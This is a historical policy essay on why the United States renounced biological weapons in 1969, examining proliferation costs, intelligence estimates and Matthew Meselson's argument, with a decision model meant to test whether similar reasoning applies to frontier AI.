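# How falling proliferation costs changed US strategy on biological weapons, and whether the same reasoning applies to frontier AI

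## What did the United States give up in 1969?

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, which it had worked on since 1942. It would not use them, would dispose of its stocks, and would limit its research to defence. It kept its chemical and nuclear weapons. One explanation for the decision is cost. Many governments could afford to make biological weapons, and a cheap weapon of mass destruction helps a weak state more than it helps the strongest one, which already has nuclear weapons. Testing that explanation requires knowing what the United States had in 1969 and what it kept.

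### Germs, poisons and toxins

A biological weapon is a living organism, such as a bacterium or virus, that a state or group delivers by some means to cause disease in people, animals or crops. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2025), a review of a century of treaties, gives a definition in which the agent works because it multiplies inside its victim. A chemical weapon is a poison, such as mustard gas or a nerve agent, that injures people directly and does not multiply.

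*US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969) describes how biological and chemical weapons differ in military use. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group, a committee of US agencies, wrote this top secret report for the National Security Council, the president's forum for foreign and defence policy. Germs need time to incubate, so they are of little use when a commander wants a quick result. But a small amount can infect hundreds of square miles, and the disease may spread beyond the target. Chemical agents act fast, but an army must deliver far more of them.

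Toxins fall in between because they are poisons that living things make but are not themselves alive. The toxin that causes botulism, for instance, comes from a bacterium but harms only the person who receives a dose.

### The programme from 1942 to 1969

The American programme began as a precaution. In the autumn of 1941 Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, asked the National Academy of Sciences to survey the danger, and in February 1942 its committee concluded that biological warfare was feasible. That April Stimson wrote to President Roosevelt that germ warfare was "dirty business" but that the country had to be ready for it, according to a history written by Army staff in 1977 (U.S. Army, 2009). A small civilian agency under George W. Merck, of the Merck pharmaceutical company, ran the work at first. In 1943 the Army began to build laboratories at Camp Detrick (later Fort Detrick) in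 Frederick, Maryland, and in 1944 it took over the whole programme, which employed 3,900 people at its wartime peak. A factory in Indiana was meant to fill bombs for retaliation, but it had made only a harmless stand-in organism when the war ended. The drug company Pfizer then bought the site.

The Korean War revived production because military leaders feared that the Soviet Union would join the fighting. In February 1951 the Army broke ground on a new factory at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas, which eventually cost about $90 million. The plant began growing the bacterium that causes undulant fever in the spring of 1954 and added the deadlier agent of tularemia a year later. Dugway Proving Ground in Utah had space for outdoor releases of live pathogens. In 1961 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara ordered a reassessment, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff estimated that a full range of biological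 and chemical weapons would cost about $4 billion. The military bought far less than that, but it enlarged Pine Bluff, which made six different agents between 1964 and 1967.

Planners sorted these agents by their intended effect:

- **Lethal agents** were meant to kill. They included anthrax, of which the United States still held 220 pounds in 1970, according to Wampler (2001), in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*, a guide to the declassified records.
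- **Incapacitating agents**, such as Q fever and Venezuelan equine encephalitis, were meant to disable people for a time without lasting harm. The Army was never sure that it could predict their effects or stop them from spreading.
- **Anti-crop agents** attacked food supplies. The first American biological weapon ready for use after the war, in 1951, was a bomb for spreading disease in Soviet wheat and rye, and in the 1960s the Army also grew rice blast, a fungus.

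Living agents decay in storage, so the stocks needed constant replacement. National Security Council staff noted in October 1969 that the year's replacement wheat rust came to 16 tons and cost $800,000.

Accounts differ on how much the United States gave up. According to *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, the programme had just reached fruition after 25 years of effort. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's inventory was more modest: eight aircraft spray devices, no missiles able to deliver germs, no large stock of dry agent for use against people, and small quantities in devices for special operations. Both descriptions can be true, because the United States knew how to grow, store and spread several diseases and had a working plant, but had few weapons ready for use at short notice. The plant was arguably a larger loss than the weapons. Without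 it, the group estimated, the country would need two to three years to produce militarily useful quantities again.

### Trials in secret

Much of the knowledge came from open-air trials that were secret at the time. In October 1948 a Defense Department committee on sabotage warned that the country was highly vulnerable to a covert germ attack, and proposed tests in ventilation systems, subways and water supplies with organisms thought to be harmless. The Army ran the first large trial of this kind in San Francisco Bay in September 1950, releasing two species of bacteria and fluorescent particles to see how far a cloud would travel.

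In June 1966 a team spread one of the same bacteria in three subway lines under mid-Manhattan, from inside the tunnels and from the street above. The Army calculated from the readings that a rush-hour attack with a real pathogen would expose large numbers of people to infectious doses. The Army, which was running the tests, relied on its own experts' judgement that the test organisms were totally harmless, and the passengers had no say in it.

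Other trials used real pathogens. In 1951 researchers released hog cholera virus over pigs at an air base in Florida. The Army also exposed human volunteers to pathogens at Fort Detrick and in Utah. Some were Seventh-day Adventist soldiers who breathed in Q fever bacteria.

### What it cost

The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group calculated the costs of the biological and chemical programmes separately, which few earlier documents had done carefully. Its figures for 1969, in millions of dollars, were as follows.

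| | Biological | Chemical |
|---|---|---|
| Research, development and testing | 29.4 | 58 |
| Buying or replacing stocks and equipment | 1.5 | 95 |
| Plants, depots and construction | 5.5 | 19 |
| Total | 36.4 | 172 |

Biological work thus took about 17 per cent of the combined sum. The share that went to weapons was smaller still, because the research budget also paid for vaccines, detectors and other defences. None of the chemical money bought new lethal agents. The largest item was $57 million for tear gas and similar riot control agents and the weapons to deliver them, much of it for the war in Vietnam. Spending on biological research had been falling since its peak of $39 million in 1964, as the war absorbed funds.

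Ending the programme therefore saved the United States very little. But the argument from cheapness depends on what other states would have to pay for a similar weapon, not on how much the United States saved.

### A doctrine that nobody had written down

Officials had never settled when the United States would use these weapons. During the Second World War its policy was to use them only in retaliation, which President Truman confirmed in 1950. In March 1956, after Soviet commanders spoke of chemical and biological weapons as part of any future war, President Eisenhower approved a policy of being prepared to use them in a general war wherever they made US forces more effective. Two years later the government extended this policy to limited wars. In January 1963 it withdrew the document that contained the policy and did not replace it with anything comparable.

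By 1969, according to the National Security Council staff, the United States had renounced first use of lethal germs, but its policy on incapacitating and anti-crop agents was "uncertain and undefined". Military instructions required the president's approval for any use of biological weapons, but the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group could find no presidential order requiring it.

In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, Nixon (1969) recalled that during his eight years on the National Security Council as Eisenhower's vice-president, any appraisal of these weapons was "really considered taboo". This is only partly fair, since according to the Army's history the Council discussed the policy on their use at least four times between 1955 and 1960. It seems to have spent much less effort on whether the weapons were worth having.

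### The announcement

In his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), Nixon announced that the United States renounced the use of lethal biological weapons and all other methods of biological warfare. It would confine its biological research to defensive measures such as immunisation, and the Defense Department would recommend how to dispose of the existing stocks. Nixon also backed the aims of a British draft treaty against biological warfare, which until then only Canada had supported.

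Nixon's stated reason was that such weapons had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences", including epidemics that might spread around the world. Neither text mentions their low price or the danger that poorer states would get them. Presidents don't always give all their reasons in public, so the classified review that preceded the speech is better evidence of his.

The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), which national security adviser Henry Kissinger sent to the departments as binding instructions, let the United States keep its defensive biological research and its chemical weapons. The research could include offensive work on an agent where researchers needed it to design a defence, a permission that leaves a good deal to judgement. The United States kept about 30,000 tons of chemical agent to deter a chemical attack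 and to respond to one. Nixon renounced only the first use of chemical weapons, reaffirming that commitment for lethal chemicals and extending it to incapacitating ones.

Even that promise did not cover tear gas or herbicides, both of which American forces were using in Vietnam. Troops fired tear gas into bunkers to drive people out, and used 1,600 tons of it in the 18 months before the review. They sprayed herbicides to strip cover from roadsides and destroy crops. The government wound down the spraying through a separate decision, and the *Memo for President Geneva Protocol* (1971) gave about May of that year as the end of defoliation.

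The November decision also did not mention toxins. After a short dispute over whether they counted as chemical or biological, Nixon gave them up on 14 February 1970. The Army destroyed its antipersonnel stocks between May 1971 and May 1972 and finished destroying its anti-crop agents in February 1973. The biological weapons plant at Pine Bluff became a toxicology centre, and cancer researchers took over laboratories at Fort Detrick. In 1975 a Senate committee learned that, despite Nixon's decisions, the Central Intelligence Agency had kept a small store of its own, including shellfish toxin and 100 grams of anthrax.

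### The two treaties

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans the use in war of poison gas and bacteriological methods of warfare. It does not stop a state from making, storing or selling such weapons, and it has no means of checking compliance. The United States had endorsed its principles for decades, but the Senate had never approved it, and Nixon now asked for that approval. Disagreement over tear gas and herbicides delayed the vote for five years. The Senate approved the Protocol after President Ford's administration agreed to renounce most first use of both, a concession Iklé announced to Congress in *Statement by the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*.

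The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) closed the larger gap. It grew out of the British draft, opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and came into force in 1975. Its members may not develop, produce or stockpile biological or toxin weapons and must destroy existing stocks, but they may work on defences. It has no compulsory inspections and relies mainly on trust, which the Soviet Union secretly abused. Ford signed the ratification of both agreements on 22 January 1975, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*.

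### Five terms and two questions

A few terms are needed to state the argument about cheapness exactly. A quiet lake with a single motorboat on it can illustrate them.

*Proliferation cost* is the money, time, skill and risk it takes for another state or group to acquire a capability. If one family on a lake has a boat, the proliferation cost for the next family is the price of a boat and the weeks it takes to learn to handle one. *Diffusion* is the spread of a capability from its first holder to others by copying, theft, trade or independent work, as when the neighbours buy or build their own boats.

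*Restraint* is a state's decision not to build, use or release a capability that it could have. *Denial* is a state's effort to keep a capability from others while keeping it for itself. *Renunciation* is restraint that a state declares publicly and applies to a whole class of weapon, as Nixon did with biological weapons in 1969.

Did the low cost of proliferation drive Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons, or did military doubts, politics and moral revulsion weigh more? And if rivals can soon and cheaply copy the abilities of frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), would the same logic lead the state that is ahead to hold those models back?

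## How cheap were biological weapons for other states in the 1960s?

The argument from cheapness assumes that many governments could have had biological weapons by 1969 if they had wanted them. People who make it often conflate three claims: that the weapons were cheap in absolute terms, that they were cheap compared with nuclear weapons, and that they were getting cheaper. Each can be true without the others. For example, biological weapons could have cost less than nuclear weapons but still have been too expensive for many governments, and their cost might not have been falling.

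Nixon's advisers could act only on what they believed biological weapons would cost other states, so even a mistaken estimate could have influenced them.

### What US officials believed

In November 1963 the president's national security adviser asked the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency to study chemical and biological warfare. The agency wanted to know whether more states were likely to acquire such weapons. Thomas Hughes, head of the State Department's intelligence bureau, passed the question on to the Director of Central Intelligence and asked for a formal estimate covering 1964 to 1967 (Hughes 1964, *Letter to Mr. John McCone from Thomas L. Hughes*).

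Hughes attached a list of questions, several of them about cost. He asked how much a state would have to spend on a battlefield capability, and how much on a token one, meaning enough to cause mass casualties in one or a few cities of a traditional enemy. He also asked whether governments saw these weapons as a "poor man's substitute" for nuclear arms, how much defences would add to the cost, and whether a state could hire foreign experts to do the work. Another question was how the spread of the weapons would affect the conflicts between Egypt and Israel and between India and Pakistan.

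The intelligence agencies answered that October in National Intelligence Estimate 4–64, *Likelihood of a Proliferation of BW and CW Capabilities* (1964). (BW and CW are biological and chemical warfare.) They looked about three years ahead and left out assassination, small-scale terrorism, and the Soviet Union and its Warsaw Pact allies, which other estimates covered.

The agencies judged that any reasonably modern state, and many less developed ones, would meet few obstacles in acquiring some biological weapons capability. The basic technology was in open sources, civilian industry could be adapted, and an offensive capability large enough for most states' likely needs would have "relatively small" costs. They thought almost any semi-industrialised country could easily acquire enough for one or two attacks on important targets. The published conclusions contain no dollar figures, although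 Hughes had asked for them.

Yet the agencies saw no trend towards the spread of either kind of weapon and did not expect one in the next few years. One of their reasons was the low cost itself. If a state could get these weapons easily, so could its enemies. A prudent government would therefore want defences too, and protecting civilians would raise the price "almost prohibitively". The agencies also pointed to a nearly universal abhorrence of the weapons and to military doctrines that dealt mostly with defence. They did worry about a snowball effect, in which middle-sized and smaller rivals armed out of fear of each other.

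The declassified text does not name the countries whose prospects the agencies judged. Three paragraphs and a small table are still secret and may contain those judgements. The finding of no trend also deserves some caution, because a small biological weapons programme looks much like ordinary medical research. Cross and Carus (2025) recall in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* that Allied intelligence overrated Germany's programme in the Second World War and had little idea of the size of Japan's. Late in the Cold War, US intelligence grossly underestimated the Soviet programme.

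The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency was more worried about proliferation than the estimate suggested it should be. In *Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (1966), its deputy director, Adrian Fisher, objected that a Defense Department draft policy circulated in December 1964 and a State Department draft from May 1965 both gave too little weight to the threat of proliferation. Fisher accepted that studies from early 1964 had found no imminent spread, but he saw a growing number of signs since then, particularly in Israel, Egypt, Iraq and Indonesia, that might be "the beginnings of a dangerous trend".

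Fisher was describing a rise in interest, not a fall in price. The published part of the memorandum contains no costs, and it does not separate signs of biological weapons work from signs of chemical weapons work. Fisher also called it a "hypothesis" that the spread of lethal chemical and biological weapons harmed the United States.

In 1966 the officials who worried most about proliferation did not conclude that the United States should renounce its own chemical and biological weapons. Most of the proposed remedies were meant to keep other states from getting such weapons. The United States would help no other state acquire lethal ones, would share technical data only with its existing partners, Britain, Canada, Australia and France, and would keep close control of public information. It would not seek a treaty against the spread of these weapons until it had one for nuclear weapons. Fisher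 did not suggest that the United States give up its own weapons first, and he thought their elimination everywhere should wait until inspectors could verify it.

### The price of a token weapon and the price of an arsenal

U Thant, the Secretary-General of the United Nations, warned in September 1968 that almost every country might gain access to chemical and biological weapons, which small laboratories or factories could make "quite cheaply, quickly and secretly". The General Assembly then asked him for a report, and he appointed fourteen experts from countries including the United States, the Soviet Union, India, Mexico and Ethiopia. The United Nations published their report, *Chemical and Bacteriological (Biological) Weapons and the Effects of Their Possible Use*, in July 1969. U Thant repeated his warning in the foreword, but the experts concluded that these weapons were "not a cheap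 substitute for other kinds of weapon".

The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different costs. U Thant was writing about making the agent. The experts counted everything a state would need to rely on the weapon in war, including testing grounds, special storage, trained staff, safety measures, and aircraft or other means of delivery. They noted that a squadron of modern bombers costs far more than the bombs it carries. A state would also have to pay for conventional forces, since no army could depend on chemical or biological weapons alone. Organising delivery on a large scale could be "economically disastrous for many countries".

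Defence cost more still. The experts estimated that shelters, detectors, warning systems and medical aid for a developed country of 100 million to 200 million people would cost more than $15 billion to $25 billion, and they did not think even this would buy full protection. A government willing to leave its own people exposed could skip most of the expense, so the high cost of defence was a weaker barrier to the states that worried Washington most than to cautious ones.

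On limited capabilities, the experts agreed with the American intelligence agencies that any developing country could acquire one, either by building a rudimentary one itself or by getting a more advanced one from another state.

Even with a $90 million plant and a yearly budget of about $36 million, the United States had few weapons ready for use. These sums were small for a superpower but large for most of the states on Fisher's list. Biological weapons were therefore cheap in absolute terms only for a government that would settle for a token capability.

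### A dollar per square kilometre

Writers on biological weapons often repeat a cost comparison that they attribute to a UN panel of experts in 1969. In this comparison, attacking a civilian population would cost about $2,000 per square kilometre with conventional weapons, $800 with nuclear weapons, $600 with nerve gas and $1 with biological weapons. Some versions attribute the figures to experts who appeared before the panel rather than to its members.

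The comparison has no traceable source. It would most naturally appear in the 1969 report, but that report's chapter on economic and security implications contains no such figures. The United Nations experts called it "hazardous" and often futile to compare different classes of weapon, because a weapon should be judged by whether it achieves a particular military purpose, and neither the area it devastates nor the number of casualties measures that.

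The panel did publish a different cost comparison. *Horrors Beyond Control Of Mankind*, a N.Z. Press Association dispatch of July 1969, reports that the experts put the investment over several years at $5 billion to $10 billion for a one-megaton nuclear weapon, and at $1 billion to $5 billion each for a quantity of nerve agent and a quantity of biological agent. On those figures, a biological programme might cost anywhere from a tenth as much as a nuclear one to the same amount. In the untraced comparison, nuclear weapons cost 800 times as much as biological ones.

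Part of the gap comes from the costs each comparison leaves out. A price per square kilometre can include the cost of one more attack but not the cost of the programme that makes attacks possible. Suppose a state spends $1 billion on a programme, and each square kilometre it attacks then costs a further $1. If it attacks 1,000 square kilometres, it has paid about $1 million for each of them. Even if the $1 figure were accurate, a government could learn almost nothing from it about whether it could afford the weapon.

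The panel's range is wide, and even its lower end is far above what the United States was spending. At the 1969 rate, the American programme would have taken 27 years to spend $1 billion. The experts were presumably estimating the cost of a much fuller arsenal than the Army ever had. Even so, biological weapons come out as cheaper than nuclear weapons in every source from the period. U Thant contrasted them with the enormous financial and scientific resources that nuclear weapons required. The experts wrote that the burden might not seem excessive beside that of nuclear weapons. The American agencies thought that some states might want chemical or biological weapons as the "best available substitute" for nuclear ones.

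Biological weapons were cheaper than nuclear weapons but not equivalent to them. U Thant put the destructive power of nuclear weapons several orders of magnitude above that of chemical and biological weapons. Biological weapons also had the military drawbacks that the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group listed in its review of the American programme, so a poor state that bought them would get a much less dependable weapon.

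### Skill as part of the price

Officials in the 1960s mostly considered what a government could buy or look up, such as equipment, buildings and published science. Later research has concentrated on tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by practice and find hard to pass on in writing. If a programme depends on tacit knowledge, developing weapons also takes years of trial and error that don't appear in a budget.

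Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that the scarce resource is a competently managed team that has worked together for a long time. She drew on interviews with scientists from the former American and Soviet programmes and compared these with smaller efforts elsewhere. Such teams are hard to assemble and easy to break up, and secrecy makes it harder for their members to learn from each other's mistakes. She gives the example of a Soviet plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, which needed several years to reproduce a weapon that the Soviet military had already developed, although it had written instructions and experienced staff from other sites.

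Kathleen Vogel, who studies science and security policy, reaches a similar view in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013). She found that US intelligence analysts assessing biological threats tend to focus on the technology and neglect the people who have to make it work. When scientists announced in 2002 that they had built a poliovirus from its published genetic sequence, for instance, many commentators took this as proof that anyone could do the same. Vogel found that the experiment depended on hands-on skills that even other professional laboratories had trouble reproducing.

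The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo is the best-known test of whether money is enough to make an effective biological weapon. In the early 1990s it had thousands of members, including trained scientists, and most estimates put its assets in the hundreds of millions of dollars. It tried for several years to use botulinum toxin and anthrax against people in and around Tokyo, but no one is known to have fallen ill. The sect then turned to chemical weapons, and its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands.

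For *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), Danzig, Sageman, Leighton and colleagues interviewed former members of the sect, some of them on death row. They attributed its failure to make effective biological weapons partly to gaps in skill and partly to how the sect was run. Its leaders could supply money and staff at once, but their authority also discouraged honest assessment of the results. The sect also made bad choices, such as releasing a harmless vaccine strain of anthrax. It was secretive, rushed and led by a man who thought the end of the world was near, so its failure is a poor guide to what a government could have managed.

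States can train people openly in hospitals and vaccine institutes, and they can wait. They may also be able to import expertise, which is why Hughes asked about foreign experts in 1964. *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks*, a paper on preventing state programmes, assumes that governments have so much money and trained staff that outsiders can do little to limit what they can build, so its proposals aim to change what governments want. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, by contrast, questions policymakers' common assumption that terrorists have the skills and resources for mass-casualty attacks. The need for tacit knowledge was therefore probably a high barrier for a group like Aum and a lower one for a state, where it would mostly have caused delay.

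It is uncertain how long another country would have needed to start producing biological weapons. A country without America's experience would presumably have taken longer than the two to three years that the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group estimated the United States would need to restart production.

Cross and Carus count only about two dozen states that have organised biological weapons programmes since 1900. Most of these programmes had fewer than 100 staff and never possessed an effective weapon, and only the United States and the Soviet Union are known to have become able to spread agents on a large scale. Cross and Carus argue that governments had no reason to persist because they saw little military use for the weapons, not because of the cost. Some programmes began because an influential scientist wanted one, and looked for a military purpose afterwards. A small programme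 may have failed because the work was too hard or because its government didn't care much about it, so these counts don't show how much skill mattered.

### Were the costs falling?

The claim that biological weapons were getting cheaper has the least evidence behind it. Neither the published conclusions of the 1964 estimate nor the UN chapter on costs compares the price of a biological weapon in one year with its price in another. The American agencies said the weapons were already within reach, and Fisher described new signs of interest. The UN experts did report a change in the weapons themselves. They wrote that the potential for building an arsenal had grown considerably in recent years as the agents became more numerous, more toxic and more varied in their effects.

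One can still argue from what the experts wrote about industry that costs were falling. The knowledge needed for biological weapons overlapped with what a vaccine industry needed, and many countries had that knowledge by 1969. As medicine and industry spread, a government that wanted a weapon would have had less left to pay for. It is reasonable to infer from this that costs fell, at least for a simple capability, but not how fast. The inference does not extend to a large modern arsenal, because the experts expected the difficulties to grow with the scale and complexity of the system. The cost of experience also might not have fallen along with the cost of equipment.

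The evidence therefore supports only the claim that biological weapons were cheaper than nuclear weapons, and a more modest version of it than the dollar-per-square-kilometre figure implies. Biological weapons were cheap in absolute terms only at the token level, and nobody in the 1960s seems to have shown that their price was falling. Even so, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson based an argument against the American programme on the existing cost gap between the two kinds of weapon.

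## Why would a cheap weapon be bad for the strongest state?

In the summer of 1963, Meselson was a consultant in Washington to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. He had moved from nuclear questions, where he thought he could add little, to biological weapons, which nobody else at the agency was studying. His clearance let him visit Fort Detrick. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview he gave at 94, he said a colonel there showed him a building about seven storeys high with fake windows, where the Army made anthrax spores in a 10,000-gallon reactor. When Meselson asked why, the colonel said anthrax would be cheaper than nuclear weapons as a strategic weapon, meaning one for attacking an enemy's homeland rather than its troops in the field.

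Meselson decided that the weapon's low cost, which the colonel had given as the reason to make it, was the best reason not to. He argued that much of the United States' advantage came from being able to afford nuclear weapons when most countries could not, and he illustrated the point by asking the interviewer to imagine hydrogen bombs that cost a dollar each. In his view, the United States should want strategic weapons to be "so expensive that nobody could afford them but us", or failing that, affordable only to its friends.

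### The argument in his papers of the 1960s

Meselson told this story some sixty years after the event, when he knew how things had turned out. The remark about cost at least predates the interview. In *Corrections and comments on text from Bill Broad*, Meselson (2001) reviewed a journalist's account of the same summer. He corrected what it said about his questions to the Central Intelligence Agency but did not change the colonel's remark.

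Better evidence is Meselson's review of *Tomorrow's Weapons, Chemical and Biological* in the October 1964 Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The book was by a retired general who wanted more public support for such weapons. Meselson objected that "radically cheap" weapons of mass destruction would do less to strengthen the big powers than to arm dozens of relatively weak countries, and perhaps private groups and individuals. He wrote that great powers obviously gained by keeping war very expensive.

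Meselson's 1964 review includes a step that is missing from the interview. He wrote only that effective biological weapons could become cheap if somebody solved the technical problems of spreading the agent. He thought it fortunate that this would be hard, since it would take costly research and large trials, including trials on people. But once any nation had done the work, the technique would almost certainly reach others despite that nation's security precautions. He concluded that great powers should keep their research, development and doctrine strictly defensive.

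Meselson argued that the proliferation cost depended partly on what the great powers chose to develop. This matters because a weapon that would be cheap whatever the strongest state did would worry that state without giving it a reason to stop developing it.

Meselson made the same argument to senators on 30 April 1969, in a closed hearing printed that June as the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Chemical and Biological Warfare* (1969). Senator Stuart Symington suggested that any angry country could take a room somewhere and start an epidemic. Meselson doubted that even Switzerland or Israel could make a reliable biological weapon without a large programme of research and testing. In his written statement he added that copying a weapon usually takes much less effort than inventing one. Smaller states' access to biological weapons would therefore depend heavily on the great powers'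 programmes and, for a limited time, on how well the great powers kept the results secret.

That September Meselson wrote *The United States and the Geneva Protocol of 1925* (1969), a paper on the treaty against using such weapons. He argued that the United States would "lose nothing" by giving up the option to use lethal germs first, because its nuclear forces could already destroy populations. Its main interest was to keep other countries from acquiring germ weapons. He also noted that if the treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons succeeded, germ weapons would remain as a much simpler and cheaper way for a state to threaten a large city. The paper recommended only a promise not to use the weapons first, which was less than Nixon announced two months later.

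The interview is therefore accurate on the main point, but it makes the weapon sound cheaper than Meselson thought it was in the 1960s.

Others were making similar arguments by then. In the late 1960s, Time's *Toward the Doomsday Bug* suggested that easy availability was perhaps the worst thing about chemical and biological weapons, since more owners meant a greater chance that one would be tempted to use them. Han Swyter, a former Defense Department adviser, told the National Academy of Sciences in October 1969 that the spread of these weapons would tend to "change the world's balance of power, reducing ours". Wright (1990), in *Preventing a Biological Arms Race*, quotes Swyter and the 1964 review, and thinks this reasoning may have been decisive for Nixon.

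### What the leader would lose

It is not obvious why a weak state's biological weapons would be bad for the United States. Meselson himself told the senators that it would be "absolutely lunatic" to attack a nuclear power with them. The disease would take days to appear and germs do not damage missiles, so the victim could still retaliate with its full arsenal. If he is right, the weak state could not use its cheap weapon against the strong one either.

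One reason is that a weapon can be useful without being used. Senator Clifford Case asked whether a country without nuclear weapons might hold germs to deter a first strike by threatening retaliation, and Meselson agreed that it might. A strong state would then have to be more careful with that country or its neighbours. Twenty years later, Meselson told Congress that the spread of biological weapons would greatly increase the number of nations holding American and allied populations hostage, according to a report The Christian Science Monitor faxed in 1993.

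Nuclear retaliation is also a poor answer to some attacks. Meselson accepted that small offensive uses of biological weapons were realistic, unlike a strategic strike. Symington worried about an untraceable attack on crops. The private groups Meselson mentioned in 1964 might have no territory to retaliate against.

Meselson's September paper gives an example of how a new weapon can help the weaker side, though it concerns nerve gas. If the United States used nerve gas against guerrillas, it would risk opening up a supply for them, and they could fire the gas from light mortars and rockets at army bases and cities. The army would have to fight in cumbersome protective suits, and people in the cities would demand protection. The guerrillas, scattered among civilians, would offer no comparable targets.

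### How the leader's own programme helps others

A state that builds a weapon first can make it easier or more attractive for other states to acquire one, even if it plans to share nothing.

Governments in the 1960s could not be sure that biological weapons would work. Meselson told the senators that an anthrax warhead might be highly lethal over thousands of square miles, or it might kill nobody. To decide how many aircraft to send, commanders need to know how large a dose makes a person ill. The United States spent heavily on finding out. Army researchers exposed hundreds of volunteers to tularemia, as Meselson recalled to Statecraft. In 1964 a Navy-type attack jet sprayed live bacteria near caged monkeys on tugboats in the Pacific. Jonathan Tucker, a specialist in these weapons, writes in Issues in Science and Technology that one cloud travelled more than 60 miles before it stopped being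 infectious.

Those results were secret, so they could not help anyone else. But the Army revealed some of its confidence in its unclassified field manual of 1966, which included a table of three diseases with invented names. According to the table, one fighter aircraft with a spray tank could cover 1,000 square kilometres and make half the people there ill with "Toledo infection", which killed at least 90 per cent of those who caught it. Meselson told the senators that the figures fairly illustrated what to expect from real agents.

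A government cannot undo such a demonstration by ending its programme, but it can cast doubt on what was shown. Tucker interprets Nixon's renunciation as an attempt to mislead other countries into believing that biological weapons had little military use.

Meselson expected methods to spread despite secrecy. The Stepnogorsk plant took years to copy a Soviet weapon, which suggests that he overrated the danger from documents. Finished material and trained people help a copier more. In *The Killers in the Lab* (2008), the arms control specialist Elisa Harris points out that the anthrax powder in the letters posted in the United States in 2001 was a formulation first made at Fort Detrick. The government blamed a senior Army biodefence scientist. Fort Detrick had by then worked only on defence for three decades, so renouncing the weapon had not removed the risk of a leak.

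Meselson thought a small power would probably develop biological weapons only as a deterrent, and that even this would be extremely risky unless large powers had already made it acceptable to possess the weapons or threaten to use them. Once a great power has built them, another government that does the same can point to the precedent.

Renouncing a weapon removes the precedent, and renunciation works best when the rule is simple. Meselson quoted the economist Thomas Schelling's observation that governments can settle on "no gas" without negotiating, whereas a rule that allows some gas in some circumstances raises endless questions. Nixon's decision of November 1969 fits this point better for biological weapons, which he gave up altogether, than for chemical weapons, where his restrictions did not cover tear gas and herbicides.

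Rivals may build a weapon because they fear being without it. Meselson thought that American testing and the plant at Pine Bluff might have made other governments unsure of US intentions. He warned that using tear gas on a large scale in Vietnam could lead other countries to start or expand chemical programmes, and possibly biological ones. In 1989 he told Congress that the American biological programme had been "pioneering an easily duplicated technology" and was likely to inspire imitators.

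In 2001 Meselson worried that even loud American warnings about the country's own vulnerability might encourage other governments to start programmes. Some of these might begin as defensive and become offensive.

### A simple model

Meselson never put his argument into a formula. The model below is only an illustration, with invented numbers. It compares what a leading state can expect from keeping a weapons programme with what it can expect from renouncing the weapon.

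- *n* is the number of other states or groups that might acquire the weapon.
- *p1* is the chance that each of them acquires it if the leader keeps its programme, and *p0* is the chance if the leader ends it.
- *L* is what the leader loses each time one of them succeeds.
- *R* is the diplomatic gain from renouncing.
- *B* is the weapon's *added value*, meaning what it gives the leader beyond what its other weapons already provide.
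- *H* is the value of the hedge that the leader gives up, such as being able to respond quickly if a rival's secret programme turns out to matter.

If the leader keeps its programme, it should expect *n* × *p1* others to acquire the weapon. Its net position is B + H − n·p1·L. If it renounces, it should expect *n* × *p0* acquirers, and its net position is R − n·p0·L. Renouncing is better when the second amount is larger, which simplifies to:

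**n(p1 − p0)L + R > B + H**

The left side is what the leader gains by renouncing the weapon, and the right side is what it gives up. The formula includes only how much the leader's conduct changes others' chance of getting the weapon, not the chance itself.

Suppose there are ten possible acquirers, each one that succeeds reduces the leader's payoff by 5, there is no diplomatic gain, and the weapon and the hedge are together worth 3. The result depends on how hard it is for others to get the weapon.

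| Weapon | p1 | p0 | Acquirers if the leader keeps it | Acquirers if the leader renounces | Gain from renouncing | Worth more than 3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | No |
| Moderately cheap | 0.30 | 0.20 | 3 | 2 | 5 | Yes |
| Very cheap | 0.95 | 0.93 | 9.5 | 9.3 | 1 | No |

If the weapon is expensive, few others will get it whatever the leader does, so the leader can keep its advantage. If the weapon is very cheap, nearly everyone will get it. The leader is then much worse off than in the other cases, with an expected loss of more than 46 whether or not it holds back, and restraint prevents almost none of that loss. Restraint is worthwhile only in the middle case, where others could get the weapon but the leader's conduct still affects whether they do. This claim is narrower than saying a strong state should give up any weapon that becomes cheap,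 and it is the one to test when applying the formula to other capabilities, including frontier AI.

Going by the 1964 intelligence estimate, a few crude biological weapons were close to the very cheap end of the range in 1969. A dependable weapon of the kind Meselson described to the senators was probably nearer the middle.

The table also simplifies in a pessimistic direction by assuming that almost everyone gets a weapon when it is very cheap. The 1964 estimate reported no trend towards the spread of biological weapons, so governments evidently don't always acquire weapons they could afford. Late in life, Meselson told Statecraft that the limiting step was a government's decision to have biological weapons, because making simple ones was not very difficult after that. If he was right, the leading state could still influence others when the weapon was cheap, but mainly through legitimacy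 and fear rather than by guarding techniques.

### Does anyone follow the leader's example?

Meselson's argument fails if other governments take no notice of what the strongest state does, because p1 then equals p0 and the first term of the formula is zero. There is some evidence that they take no notice. By 1969 the American programme was 27 years old but had few known imitators, and in September of that year Meselson himself wrote that no non-nuclear country was thought to have developed germ weapons. Secrecy may explain part of this, because other governments knew little about the American programme and Washington knew little about theirs.

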